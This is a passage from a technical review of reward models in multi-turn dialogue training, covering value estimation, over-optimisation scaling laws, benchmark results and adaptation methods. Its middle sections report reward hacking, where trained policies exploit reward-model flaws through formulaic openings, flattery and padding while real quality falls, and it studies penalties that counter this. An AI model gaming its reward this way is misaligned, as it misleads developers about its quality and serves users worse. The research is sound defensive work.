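$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi'}\left[Q^{\pi}(h, y)\right] \geq \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[Q^{\pi}(h, y)\right].$$

Then the new policy's conversations are at least as good overall. If the new policy writes only the first reply and the old policy writes the rest, the expected total does not fall, by assumption. The same holds when the new policy also writes the second reply, and so on until it writes every reply. Jiang and colleagues note that this is a standard result in reinforcement learning. Their contribution is that developers can apply it with RLHF tools they already have.

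The condition only involves comparing replies to the same history, so the constants that last-reply comparisons leave undetermined would not matter here. If annotators could compare replies by their true value, an ordinary reward model trained on those comparisons would be good enough for this step, but such judgements are difficult to get.

In practice the guarantee is only approximate. It assumes that the Q-function is exact and that the new policy improves after every history, but PPO improves the average over the histories it trains on. Labels from recorded conversations become noisier as conversations get longer and users less predictable. The starting policy also has to succeed sometimes, since a policy that never closes a deal produces only labels of zero. The two scripts would have a similar problem if the policy never asked a question, because no recorded conversation would show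 what asking leads to.

The November 2025 version described the method without experiments. A later version names the method IterPO and replaces PPO with GRPO, a related algorithm that scores each reply relative to others sampled for the same prompt. It tests the method on six simulated negotiations, with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct playing both sides. Each of four rounds produced 400 training conversations. The table shows the average discounted reward on new negotiations. The single-turn variant treats every turn as a separate problem and ignores later rewards.

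| Negotiation | Starting policy | Single-turn training | IterPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling an item on Craigslist | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Ultimatum game | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Deal or No Deal | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Sharing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Job interview | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Alliance between two parties | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Of the methods tested, IterPO did best in five of the six negotiations. Its lead over single-turn training was clear in Deal or No Deal and the alliance negotiation, but negligible on Craigslist. Averaged over all six, single-turn training achieved about three-fifths of IterPO's improvement. The results are averages of three runs, with standard errors of up to 0.06.

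The trained policies asked about the other side's priorities and proposed complete deals sooner, though they were not specifically rewarded for doing either. Part of the gain comes from the discount factor of 0.9, which reduces the reward for every extra turn, but the deals themselves also improved in all six settings. The rewards came from the terms of each deal, so these tests did not cover learning from human comparisons or reusing an old reward model. A developer could add up an old reward model's scores to produce the labels, but the undetermined constants would then matter again.

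### Estimating value by simulation

In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) estimate a reply's value by simulating the next few turns of the conversation, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. They don't train a value model or a reward model. Each candidate reply's reward is the average score of its simulated conversations. The score combines task success, a length penalty and a language model's rating of how interactive the conversation was.

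One of their test cases is close to the script example. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words with a particular software library. One reply gives code at once, but the code also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user did not ask for. The other reply asks about the user's requirements. A language model that scored immediate helpfulness rated the code higher. Both replies scored zero on task success, because the code was wrong and the question included no code. When two or three simulated turns were included, the question scored much higher.

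Wu and colleagues also trained policies on each kind of reward for a document-editing task. Those trained with simulated turns produced documents closer to the target than those trained on immediate rewards, and their conversations were shorter and more interactive. Simulating two turns gave a good balance between benefit and computation. Both training and testing used a simulated user, so the policies may have learned to suit that simulator.

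They also had 201 people each write a document with one of three assistants: the trained policy, the untrained Llama-3.1-8B, or the untrained model prompted to ask questions. They report that satisfaction rose 17.6% with the trained policy and that people spent 10.4% less time than with the untrained model. This is the best evidence here that training on later turns helps real users. But neither of the other assistants was trained on immediate rewards, so we can't tell from this study how much of the benefit came from rewarding later turns.

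Rewarding later turns can also make a policy ask for clarification too often. On a separate set of questions about short texts, the trained policy asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% for the untrained model. It gave direct answers to 72.3% of the clear questions, down from 90.4%. One participant in the user study complained that the assistant asked for information they had already given.

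### What this means for the old reward model

Retraining on last-reply comparisons does not by itself teach a policy to ask useful questions. If annotators judge each reply on its own, the new reward model will still give the guess in the script example the higher score, perhaps more reliably than the old one did. The comparisons reflect a reply's value to the rest of the conversation only if annotators consider what will happen next. Even when a judge was told to do this in Education Dialogue, its comparisons produced weaker policies than whole-conversation comparisons did. A developer who retrains to encourage useful questions should include whole-conversation comparisons, or show annotators how the conversation continued after each reply and collect new judgements as the policy changes.

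An old reward model can still help train a policy to ask clarifying questions, even if it gives those questions low scores. In the script example, the question leads to a reply that scores 1. If the developer adds up scores over both turns, asking scores higher than guessing, which gets 0.75, as long as the question itself scores above −0.25. A reward model that learned from single instructions to give questions low scores could score this one at −0.2, and the total for asking would still be higher, at 0.8.

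The old reward model must still judge later replies, in histories unlike those it learned from. If it scored every reply after a clarifying question 0.4 too low, the question's total would fall from 1.1 to 0.7 and the guess would score higher. This error is in the undetermined constant, so last-reply comparisons would not reveal it. Before reusing the model, a developer should check that it agrees with people's rankings of finished conversations that share an opening, including some where the policy asked a question and some where it guessed. If it does, simulated or recorded conversations may be a better use of the budget than new last-reply comparisons.

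## What happens when a policy is trained against a reused reward model

A developer can check a reused reward model on the policy's replies before training starts, but training then changes those replies, pushing them towards higher scores. A reply can score higher because it is better or because the reward model overrates it. Training reinforces both kinds of reply alike, so overrated replies can become a growing share of the policy's output.

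### How a small error grows

Suppose 1% of the policy's replies open by complimenting the user's question, and the reward model overrates these replies. About 2% of the comparisons in an ordinary test set would include one. Even if the reward model always preferred the reply with the compliment, it would still be right in about half of those comparisons, so the flaw would lower its overall accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

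Best-of-n makes the flaw much more common. If replies with a compliment always outscore those without, best-of-n picks a reply with a compliment whenever any of the *n* replies has one. That happens 15% of the time with 16 replies and 63% with 100.

Reinforcement learning can have as large an effect from a far smaller error. If the reward model overrates responses that contain a compliment by 0.1 points, the best policy under a KL penalty with InstructGPT's weight of 0.02 multiplies the odds of a compliment by e⁵, or about 148. The share of responses with a compliment then rises from 1% to 60%. In a single comparison, the same 0.1 points would move the predicted preference only from 50% to 52.5%. Developers usually stop training well before the policy reaches this optimum, but training moves the policy toward it.

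Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, distinguish errors that merely waste some of the optimisation from errors that make replies worse. Random noise belongs to the wasteful kind. If a score is the true quality *X* plus independent noise *Z*, and both follow normal distributions, the share of any gain in score that reflects a gain in quality is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

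If the noise has half the variance of the true quality, two-thirds of each gain in score is real. The replies keep improving, but more slowly than their scores.

Quality falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as the policy moves. Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better within the training comparisons, the reward model learns that longer is better, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after that stops helping. In other experiments with InstructGPT's prompts, they had seen optimised policies write very long answers where short ones would have been preferable.

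*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even unlimited comparisons of the starting model's replies generally give a reward model that is no longer the best available one once the policy has changed. A reward model that cannot represent people's preferences exactly can only approximate them, and the best approximation for the starting model's replies differs from the best one for later replies.

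Suppose a reward model can only fit a straight line from reply length to quality. Quality rises up to 300 words and then falls, but the starting model's replies are 50 to 200 words long. Even perfect data from that range gives a line that slopes upwards, which is the wrong direction for every reply over 300 words.

Ackermann and colleagues keep the prompts the same throughout their analysis. But a reward model reused for dialogue was trained on instruction-following prompts, so it may not be the best fit even when policy training begins.

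### The over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation on InstructGPT's prompts. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and called it the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they kept 10% of these for testing. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Then they optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

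Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. With the gold score set to 0 at the start, the results followed two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

A larger α makes the true reward rise faster, and a larger β makes it bend down sooner. This β is separate from the KL penalty weight, which is also written as β in earlier formulas. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve from data with *n* up to 1,000, then confirmed that it predicted results up to 60,000. The RL curve probably does not hold near *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite.

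The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2β*d*, is zero:

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true reward peaks at 1 when *d* = 2. If β rises to 0.5, the peak moves to *d* = 1 and the best true reward halves to 0.5.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so each *d* corresponds to a value of *n*, the number of replies sampled. The peak at *d* = 2 corresponds to about 147 replies, and the peak at *d* = 1 to about 6.

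| Replies sampled (*n*) | *d* | True reward, β = 0.25 | True reward, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | −0.52 |

If a developer settled on 147 replies with the first reward model and kept that number with the second, the selected replies would be no better than single random ones. The developer would not see this in the reward model's own scores, which rise with *n* in both cases.

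The RL curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), so the peak's location is even more sensitive to β. With the same invented values, doubling β moves the peak from about 20 to 2.7. These distances are not comparable with those for best-of-n, because Gao and colleagues found that RL uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement.

Larger reward models had a smaller β in these experiments. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons gave the same gold score as one, while a single pass over four times as much data did substantially better. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a policy of 6 billion parameters as for one of 1.2 billion. This suggests that a larger policy doesn't overoptimize a reward model sooner, but the researchers tried only two sizes.

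A KL penalty did not raise the peak gold score. At any *d*, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If the result holds more widely, a developer who reuses a reward model can use a stronger penalty to limit the decline, but it won't produce a better policy than stopping early would.

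Training directly on the old comparisons with DPO does not avoid over-optimisation either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the RL curve also fits the results of DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. The RL curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

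### Applying the curves to dialogue

The gold-model experiments used only prompts of the kind the reward models had trained on. No published experiment appears to have fitted α and β for a reward model reused in dialogue, so what follows is an inference.

Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to failures outside the training distribution. A reward model trained on single instructions should therefore have a larger β when it scores conversations, and the policy's true reward should peak earlier and at a lower value. Reuse could also lower α, because a reward model that ignores a peanut allergy mentioned twenty messages earlier will sometimes pick the right recipe and sometimes the wrong one, which has much the same effect as noise. If α fell from 1 to 0.8 while β rose from 0.25 to 0.5, the best true reward under best-of-n would drop from 1 to 0.32.

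The real values could be better or worse than this. The gold model also belonged to the same family as the reward models that learned from it, and its errors may have resembled theirs. People's preferences could differ from a reward model's scores in ways these experiments did not capture.

### Accuracy, best-of-n and PPO

Developers would like a reward model's test accuracy to predict how well training against it will go. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) tested whether it does, using a harder successor to RewardBench. In five of the benchmark's six areas, the reward model must score the one correct reply above three incorrect ones, so random guessing gets 25%. Most of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users.

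Benchmark accuracy predicted best-of-n performance well. The researchers generated 16 replies to each prompt with Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained with supervised fine-tuning, and used each of 113 reward models to select one. The tests covered mathematics, code, factual knowledge and following precise instructions. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average result of the replies it selected was 0.87.

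The results with PPO were different. The researchers trained the same starting model against 17 reward models and averaged its scores over nine tests. Its average before training was 54.1. The best-of-16 and PPO columns below average different tests, so scores in one cannot be compared directly with scores in the other.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
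| Built on Tulu, trained on Tulu's comparisons or a mix | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, trained on Skywork's comparisons only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Deliberately bad, trained on reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among 16 replies, but they produced poor policies. The most accurate of the 17 reward models, at 72.9, raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5, while one with an accuracy of 49.8 raised it to 60.2. Among the nine reward models in the first row, accuracy made hardly any difference.

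Some of the runs differ only in which model the reward model was built from. A Llama-based reward model trained on Tulu's comparisons led to a score of 56.4, while two Tulu-based ones trained on the same comparisons, with the same learning rate and number of passes, led to 59.5 and 60.3. The 0.8-point gap between the two Tulu-based runs gives a rough idea of the noise. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B both descend from the same pretrained Llama model, so the mismatch between them arose only from their later training.

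The choice of comparisons had a smaller effect. With a Tulu-based reward model trained only on Skywork's comparisons, the policy scored 58.5, and adding Tulu's comparisons raised this to 60.4. Tulu's comparisons used the same prompts as the PPO run and included replies written by the starting model. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two similarities, but it shows that a reward model from the right family can still be less useful when its comparisons come from elsewhere.

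Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour replies from their own base model. This preference would have little effect when all 16 replies come from one model, but PPO can change the policy's style to suit the reward model. That may be why the reward model's origins matter so much for PPO, though this plausible explanation is untested. The researchers reported the best checkpoint from each run, so overtraining alone does not explain the low PPO scores.

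In earlier successes with shared reward models, the reward model and the policies also came from the same model family. InstructGPT used one reward model to train policies of three sizes, all of them versions of GPT-3. REFUEL improved a Llama 3 policy over several turns with existing reward models that were also built on Llama 3. A developer who moves to dialogue will often switch to a newer base model at the same time, so a reused reward model has to score unfamiliar conversations from a policy built on a different base model.

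This study tested skills such as mathematics and coding, so the size of the effect in conversation is unknown. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a good reward model and use it to train their own within their own set-up. For a developer moving to dialogue, that favours reusing the old comparisons over the old weights.

### A reward model trained on the right conversations

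Retraining on comparisons from the target domain should remove much of this mismatch. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* helps to answer whether it also prevents over-optimisation. Baldo and colleagues, most of them at Sword Health, trained a policy to write a counsellor's next reply, using prompts from a private set of 10,000 samples of real conversations. The reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' annotations with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

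The policy was a version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with extra supervised fine-tuning for counselling. At each of 200 training steps, the policy generated 16 replies to each of 32 conversation histories, and the update favoured replies that scored above the average for their history.

To measure quality separately, the researchers used MindEval, a benchmark in which the policy talks to a simulated patient for ten turns and a language model rates each conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria. In a second task, a similar policy wrote short stories, and the reward model had been trained on people's preferences between stories. The table shows results from training with the reward model alone and with the penalties described below. Reward-model scores are averages over the last quarter of training.

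| Task and training | Reward-model score | Benchmark, best checkpoint | Benchmark, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 1.00 | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 0.92 | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 12.19 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with penalties | 10.93 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

In both tasks, training on the reward model alone eventually lowered the benchmark score while the reward-model score kept rising. Two other language models rated the same counselling conversations, and their scores also rose and then fell, so the decline was not specific to one judge. But a language model also played the patient, and no psychologist rated the finished conversations. Some of the gap between the reward-model and benchmark scores could reflect a difference between what psychologists prefer and what language models rate highly.

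Judging by the replies, much of the decline seems to have been real. The share that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. Replies became longer, and many restated what the user had just said or ended with a choice between two options. The criterion for repetitive and formulaic writing accounted for half of the fall in the overall score from its peak to its average late in training. Scores on the other four criteria fell too.

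In one published example, the policy failed to use the conversation. Asked what had made them smile that day, a user said they had met their wife after her dentist's appointment and had ice cream. The policy replied as if this were an old memory and asked what she was like "on that first date". A single example doesn't show how often the policy made such mistakes.

Last-reply comparisons are poorly suited to catching a habit like starting replies with "Okay". One such reply is fine, so a psychologist comparing two replies has no reason to reject it. The problem appears only when most replies start this way, which no single comparison can show.

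By the end of training on the story task, almost every story contained the word "galactic". The habits also spread to the policy's private reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of this reasoning that mentioned the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

### Penalties written during training

Baldo and colleagues responded with a method called Dynalize, which leaves the reward model unchanged and adds penalties while training runs:

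1. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies with their scores and looks for bad habits among those that scored above average.
2. It can propose one new penalty, described precisely enough to check on a single reply. The proposal needs evidence from at least two different prompts.
3. A further check rejects the proposal if an existing penalty already covers it.
4. A smaller language model checks every new reply against the current penalties.
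5. If none of the sampled replies trigger a penalty any longer, the system removes it.

The policy then trains on

$$r_t(x, y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x, y) - 0.5\,k_t(x, y),$$

where *k_t* is the number of current penalties that the reply triggers. A reply that scores 1.4 but triggers three penalties ends up with −0.1, below a plain reply that scores 0.3 and triggers none.

In counselling, the system wrote 20 penalties over the run, for habits such as asking several questions at once or explaining the science behind an exercise without being asked. The researchers checked the policy trained without penalties against the same list. Over 90% of its replies triggered at least one penalty, and the average reply triggered more than four. Replies from the policy trained with penalties triggered fewer than two on average.

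The penalised policy scored only slightly lower on the reward model, 0.92 against 1.00, and its average benchmark score late in training was 0.45 points higher. The gain was 0.46 and 0.64 with the two other judges. The penalised policy's benchmark score still fell from 3.92 to 3.80 by the end, so the penalties slowed over-optimisation but did not stop it.

Half of the 0.45-point gain came from the criterion for repetitive and formulaic writing, which is close to what the penalties target, so the gains on the other four criteria are stronger evidence of better counselling. A few penalties are also debatable. For example, repeating a client's words back is an established counselling technique, and the psychologists may have preferred it for good reason. Dynalize uses a language model to override that preference when the habit looks excessive, but no psychologists were asked whether they agreed.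 Checking every reply also adds computation to training.

### Training on several turns

The researchers then trained the policy in conversations where another language model played the patient and the policy wrote up to four replies. The reward model scored each reply in context, and the average score was the policy's reward. There was some reason to expect an improvement, because the history now included the policy's earlier replies, so the reward model could in principle give a lower score to a fourth "Okay" in a row.

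When the policy was trained on the reward model alone, MindEval scores still rose and then fell while the reward-model score kept rising. The policy developed some of the same habits, including asking several questions in one reply and asking questions that offered a choice of answers. With penalties, MindEval scores stayed high.

Rewarding several turns therefore did not protect the policy from a flawed reward model. It may even have given the policy another way to raise its score, because the average combines scores from different histories, and the comparisons do not determine the constant for each history. The study did not test for this.

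### Retraining on the exploits

Baldo and colleagues tried to fix the reward model by showing it the habits the policy had exploited. They built new preference pairs from replies saved from training. In each pair, the preferred reply triggered no penalty and scored above the 75th percentile under the old reward model. The rejected reply answered the same prompt and triggered at least one penalty. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to the original 30,000 or so, then trained a new reward model.

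The new reward model's test accuracy was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the old one. When the researchers trained a policy against the new model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell as the reward-model score climbed. Adding penalties again produced a better policy than training against the reward model alone.

Baldo and colleagues say the habits that emerged this time were mostly different. One was replying so briefly that it seemed dismissive, such as with the single word "Night." This could be an overcorrection, since many of the original penalties had targeted padding. Some old habits also returned. The penalties from both runs include asking several questions at once and restating the user's words before a question, so the new pairs had not fully removed even the faults they targeted.

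The example of the compliments would lead us to expect this nearly unchanged accuracy, since a test set of ordinary replies contains few of the extreme replies that a policy produces late in training. A developer who relied on that test set would have seen almost no difference between the two reward models and no sign that either would lead to a decline.

The retraining was also limited because no psychologist judged the new pairs. A language model classified which replies were faulty, and the old reward model helped to select the good ones, so any other biases in the old reward model could have passed into the new data. New human comparisons of the optimised policy's replies might have worked better.

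The study shows that expert comparisons from the target domain are not enough to prevent over-optimisation. It did not test a reward model trained on single instructions, so it can't show how much worse reuse would have been.

### Measuring the cost of reuse

A developer who reuses a reward model and sees quality fall late in training can't conclude that reuse was the cause, because quality might also have fallen with a retrained reward model. Given the curves, a better test is to compare the peaks. The developer would train the same starting policy against each reward model with the same settings, save checkpoints, and have people rate conversations from each checkpoint. If ratings peak at 3.5 with the reused reward model and 3.7 with the retrained one, reuse lowered the peak by an estimated 0.2. How far ratings fall after the peak matters less, because the developer can go back to the best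 checkpoint.

Choosing the best of many checkpoints favours those that scored well by chance, especially on a small test such as MindEval, which has 50 patient profiles. The developer can reduce this bias by choosing the checkpoint on one set of conversations and measuring its quality on another.

A best-of-n test takes less compute because it needs no training. Dividing the best-of-n curve by *d* gives a straight line, R/*d* = α − β*d*, so measurements at two values of *n* are enough for a rough estimate of both constants. Suppose people prefer the selected reply to a random one 65% of the time with *n* = 4 and 66% of the time with *n* = 64. The Bradley-Terry formula converts these rates to scores of 0.62 and 0.66. Dividing each score by its *d* and drawing a line through the two points gives α ≈ 1.10 and β ≈ 0.41, which puts the peak near 16 replies.

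Each of those percentages would need at least several hundred judgements, and a third value of *n* would help to check that the line is straight. A poor result would be a good reason not to reuse the reward model, while a good result would support using it for best-of-n. A developer who plans to use PPO should follow up a good result with a short training run, because the Llama-based reward models in the *REWARDBENCH 2* experiments did well at best-of-n and then failed with PPO.

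## Ways to adapt or renew an existing reward model

If an old reward model is useful in dialogue but not good enough, a developer can adapt it without starting again. Some methods need new human comparisons. Others use only unlabelled text, such as logged conversations or the policy's own replies, and cost far less. Researchers designed most of the cheaper methods for a policy whose replies change while its prompts stay the same. A move to dialogue changes the prompts too, and there is little evidence that unlabelled text can make up for that.

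### Public comparisons first, dialogue second

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021), from Anthropic, is an early example of continued training. It added a stage called preference model pretraining, in which the reward model learned from millions of pairs built from public data: Stack Exchange answers, Reddit comments, and Wikipedia edits that other users had quickly reverted as vandalism. The model then trained on a much smaller set of comparisons for the target task.

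The extra stage helped most when task data was scarce. With 500 pairs, it clearly raised the accuracy of models with more than about a billion parameters, but not of smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, large models gained less. These results are averages over preferences between summaries, a test of common sense and five sets of ethical judgements, none of which is dialogue. Anthropic later trained its dialogue reward models in the same order, but these experiments did not measure how many dialogue comparisons the extra stage saves.

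The results help answer how much the starting weights matter, a question InstructGPT left open because none of its three starting points had been trained on comparisons. They suggest that starting from weights trained on old comparisons helps most when a team can collect only a few hundred or a few thousand new ones.

The form of the old comparisons also matters. When people prefer text A to text B, the usual method trains the model to score A above B. Askell and colleagues instead turned each pair into two by writing labels in front of the texts, and trained the model to score "good: A" above "bad: A", and "bad: B" above "good: B". Models pretrained this way were about 5 percentage points more accurate than those pretrained the usual way after fine-tuning on 500 pairs, and 2 points more accurate after 5,000. The researchers think this is because ordinary comparisons teach a fixed ranking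 of texts, which the model must unlearn if the new task ranks them differently. An experiment with synthetic data appeared to support this explanation.

An off-the-shelf reward model has usually been trained on ordinary comparisons, the form that transferred less well. It may, for example, rank long answers above short ones, and training on dialogue comparisons would then have to undo that preference. A team can convert the old comparisons to the labelled form and pretrain again, but only if it has those comparisons and not just the model's weights.

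### Keeping old comparisons in the mix

Training an old reward model on dialogue alone could make it worse at judging responses to single instructions. The obvious remedy is to mix in the comparisons it was originally trained on. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained reward models on both dialogue comparisons and comparisons of summaries, a single-turn task, and accuracy did not fall on either. Summarization is only one kind of single instruction, so a broader set of old comparisons might conflict more with dialogue.

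Some conflict between old and new comparisons may be useful. Bai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Reward models trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other, but models trained on both learned to judge both, and larger models depended less on the proportions. To fit both sets, a model has to use the conversation to determine which standard applies. The same could happen with length. A rule that longer answers are better may fit many old comparisons, but it fails whenever a user has just written "make it shorter", so a model has to take the history into account to fit both.

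According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Meta started training Llama 2 with roughly 1.5 million public comparisons and kept them in the mixture throughout, while adding its own. This shows that Meta thought the old data was worth keeping, but not how much it helped.

A developer with far more old data than new also has to choose the proportions. Combining 100,000 old comparisons with 10,000 from dialogue gives a mixture that is only 9% dialogue. Repeating each dialogue comparison ten times would raise the share to half, but reward models overfit quickly when comparisons repeat. Sampling 10,000 of the old comparisons gives the same balance without repeats. Leaving out the rest loses less if training continues from the old weights, since the model has already learned from those comparisons.

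### New comparisons from the latest policy

Bai and colleagues also collected new comparisons about once a week. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with Anthropic's models and chose between two replies at every step. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons, trained a policy against it, and had the crowdworkers talk to the new policy to collect the next batch. Their data came in three parts: comparisons of replies from the initial models, of replies that an early reward model had picked from several samples, and of replies from the regularly updated policies.

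Crowdworkers preferred the policies trained this way to those trained on a fixed dataset. Better policies also added more high-quality replies to the dataset, at least according to Anthropic's own reward models. A reward model trained mostly on mediocre replies has few examples from which to learn the difference between a good reply and a very good one. Because the updated policies also had more data, the researchers ran further experiments with the dataset size held fixed, and they present the results as support for the same conclusion. All these reward models were trained on dialogue from the start, so the experiments show the value of fresh comparisons but not what is lost by reusing a single-turn reward model.

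A related experiment by Bai and colleagues suggests one way to tell when to collect new comparisons. They split a fixed dataset in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored its replies with the other. The two models' scores were similar until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores. A developer could treat such a gap as a signal to stop training and collect more data. This check would miss any fault that both models share, such as a preference for long answers that runs through the whole dataset.

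The reply that annotators choose to continue from also affects which conversation histories the reward model is trained on. Workers on the helpfulness task continued from the better reply each time, so their conversations tended to improve as they went on. The resulting data probably contains few cases like the ticket example, where a reply has to correct an earlier one. A developer could collect more of these by continuing some conversations from the rejected reply.

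New comparisons can also miss replies that the policy never writes, such as the clarifying question in the two-script example. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as a balance between exploiting what the policy already does well and exploring alternatives. Each round of its framework updates a pair of policies on all the comparisons collected so far. For dialogue, a simple way to explore would be to prompt a second copy of the policy to ask questions and have annotators compare its replies with the policy's usual ones.

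The main drawback is that human labels are expensive and slow to collect. A weekly cycle needs annotators on call, but the typical contract Lambert describes delivers comparisons over six weeks. Several groups have therefore tried to adapt reward models without new labels.

### Adapting with unlabelled text

A team building a chatbot often has many conversations without preference labels. DIAL, the method in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025), combines such unlabelled text from a new domain with labelled comparisons from an old one.

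The reward model gets a second output, called the critic, next to the one that produces the score. Training repeats these steps:

1. The critic learns to tell the reward model's internal representations of old texts from those of new texts. The gap between its average outputs for the two estimates the Wasserstein distance, which is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into the other.
2. The language model underneath changes its representations to make this distance smaller.
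3. The scoring output learns from the old comparisons with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

If the representations of old and new texts overlap, and good replies lie apart from bad ones among the old texts, the same boundary may work for the new ones. Wu and Choudhury support this with an upper bound on the reward model's error in the new domain:

$$\epsilon_{\text{new}} \leq \epsilon_{\text{old}} + \frac{K}{2}\, W_1,$$

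where *W₁* is the Wasserstein distance between the domains and *K* limits how sharply the score can change between similar texts.

The DIAL experiments used Gemma-2b, a 2-billion-parameter model, and covered four kinds of transfer. The last column gives results for a reward model trained on labels from the new domain. The first three rows give accuracy, and the fourth gives the correlation between the model's ranking and human marks.

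| Old domain to new domain | Old labels only | DIAL | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Formal to noisy internet text | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| Ten labelled examples to a full safety dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Parts of student essays to whole essays | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

None of these is a multi-turn dialogue. The last row is probably the closest, because the new texts are longer and a reader has to judge how their parts fit together. DIAL closed only about a seventh of the gap between old and new labels there. It did much better on translation, where the content stays the same and only the language changes. A simpler method, which also trained the model to imitate the preferred texts, slightly beat DIAL on the essays by this measure, with 0.562.

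Wu and Choudhury also used DIAL during PPO. After each pass, they adapted the reward model to the policy's latest replies. The policy learned faster than one trained with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts. Each prompt was a single question that might be harmful, and the policy had to decide whether to answer or refuse.

DIAL can fail by matching the wrong features of the old and new data. Wu and Choudhury give the example of a model that learns to pick the odd one out from lists of fruit with one vegetable in each. It may learn the rule "not fruit". If the new lists contain vegetables and one fruit, the model can align its representations of the old and new lists and still apply that rule, which is now wrong. Their bound uses the distance between the texts themselves, which training cannot change, since it can only bring the model's representations of them closer.

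In dialogue, a reward model trained with DIAL could match long, detailed answers to single instructions with long, detailed replies to "make it shorter". The representations would overlap well, but the model would prefer the wrong reply. Unlabelled conversations can't correct this, because they don't record which reply anyone preferred. DIAL's second training objective also works against the first, which can make training unstable.

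### Reweighting the old comparisons

Off-policy corrected reward modelling, the method that Ackermann and colleagues propose for the shift they analysed, needs no new text at all. It uses the old comparisons again but gives more weight to those whose replies the current policy is likely to write. For a comparison between replies *y_w* and *y_l* to prompt *x*, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l \mid x)},$$

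where π is the current policy and π₁ is the starting model that wrote the replies. If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting model to write the preferred reply and half as likely to write the rejected one, the comparison counts 1.5 times.

In the experiments, the developer trains the policy for 100,000 samples, retrains the reward model with the new weights, and repeats. The KL penalty now measures distance from the latest policy instead of the starting model, because the reweighted reward model should be most accurate near the latest policy.

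The tests covered summaries and single chatbot instructions, but not multi-turn dialogue. An existing 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the training labels and judged the results. On summaries, a 1-billion-parameter policy beat the reference answers 73.6% of the time after three rounds, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO. On chatbot instructions, the gains over PPO were only about three or four points, from single runs. In another summary test, GPT-4.1 nano did both the labelling and judging, and the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

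A further set of single runs on summaries separates the parts of the method:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the value function reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the KL penalty moved to the latest policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
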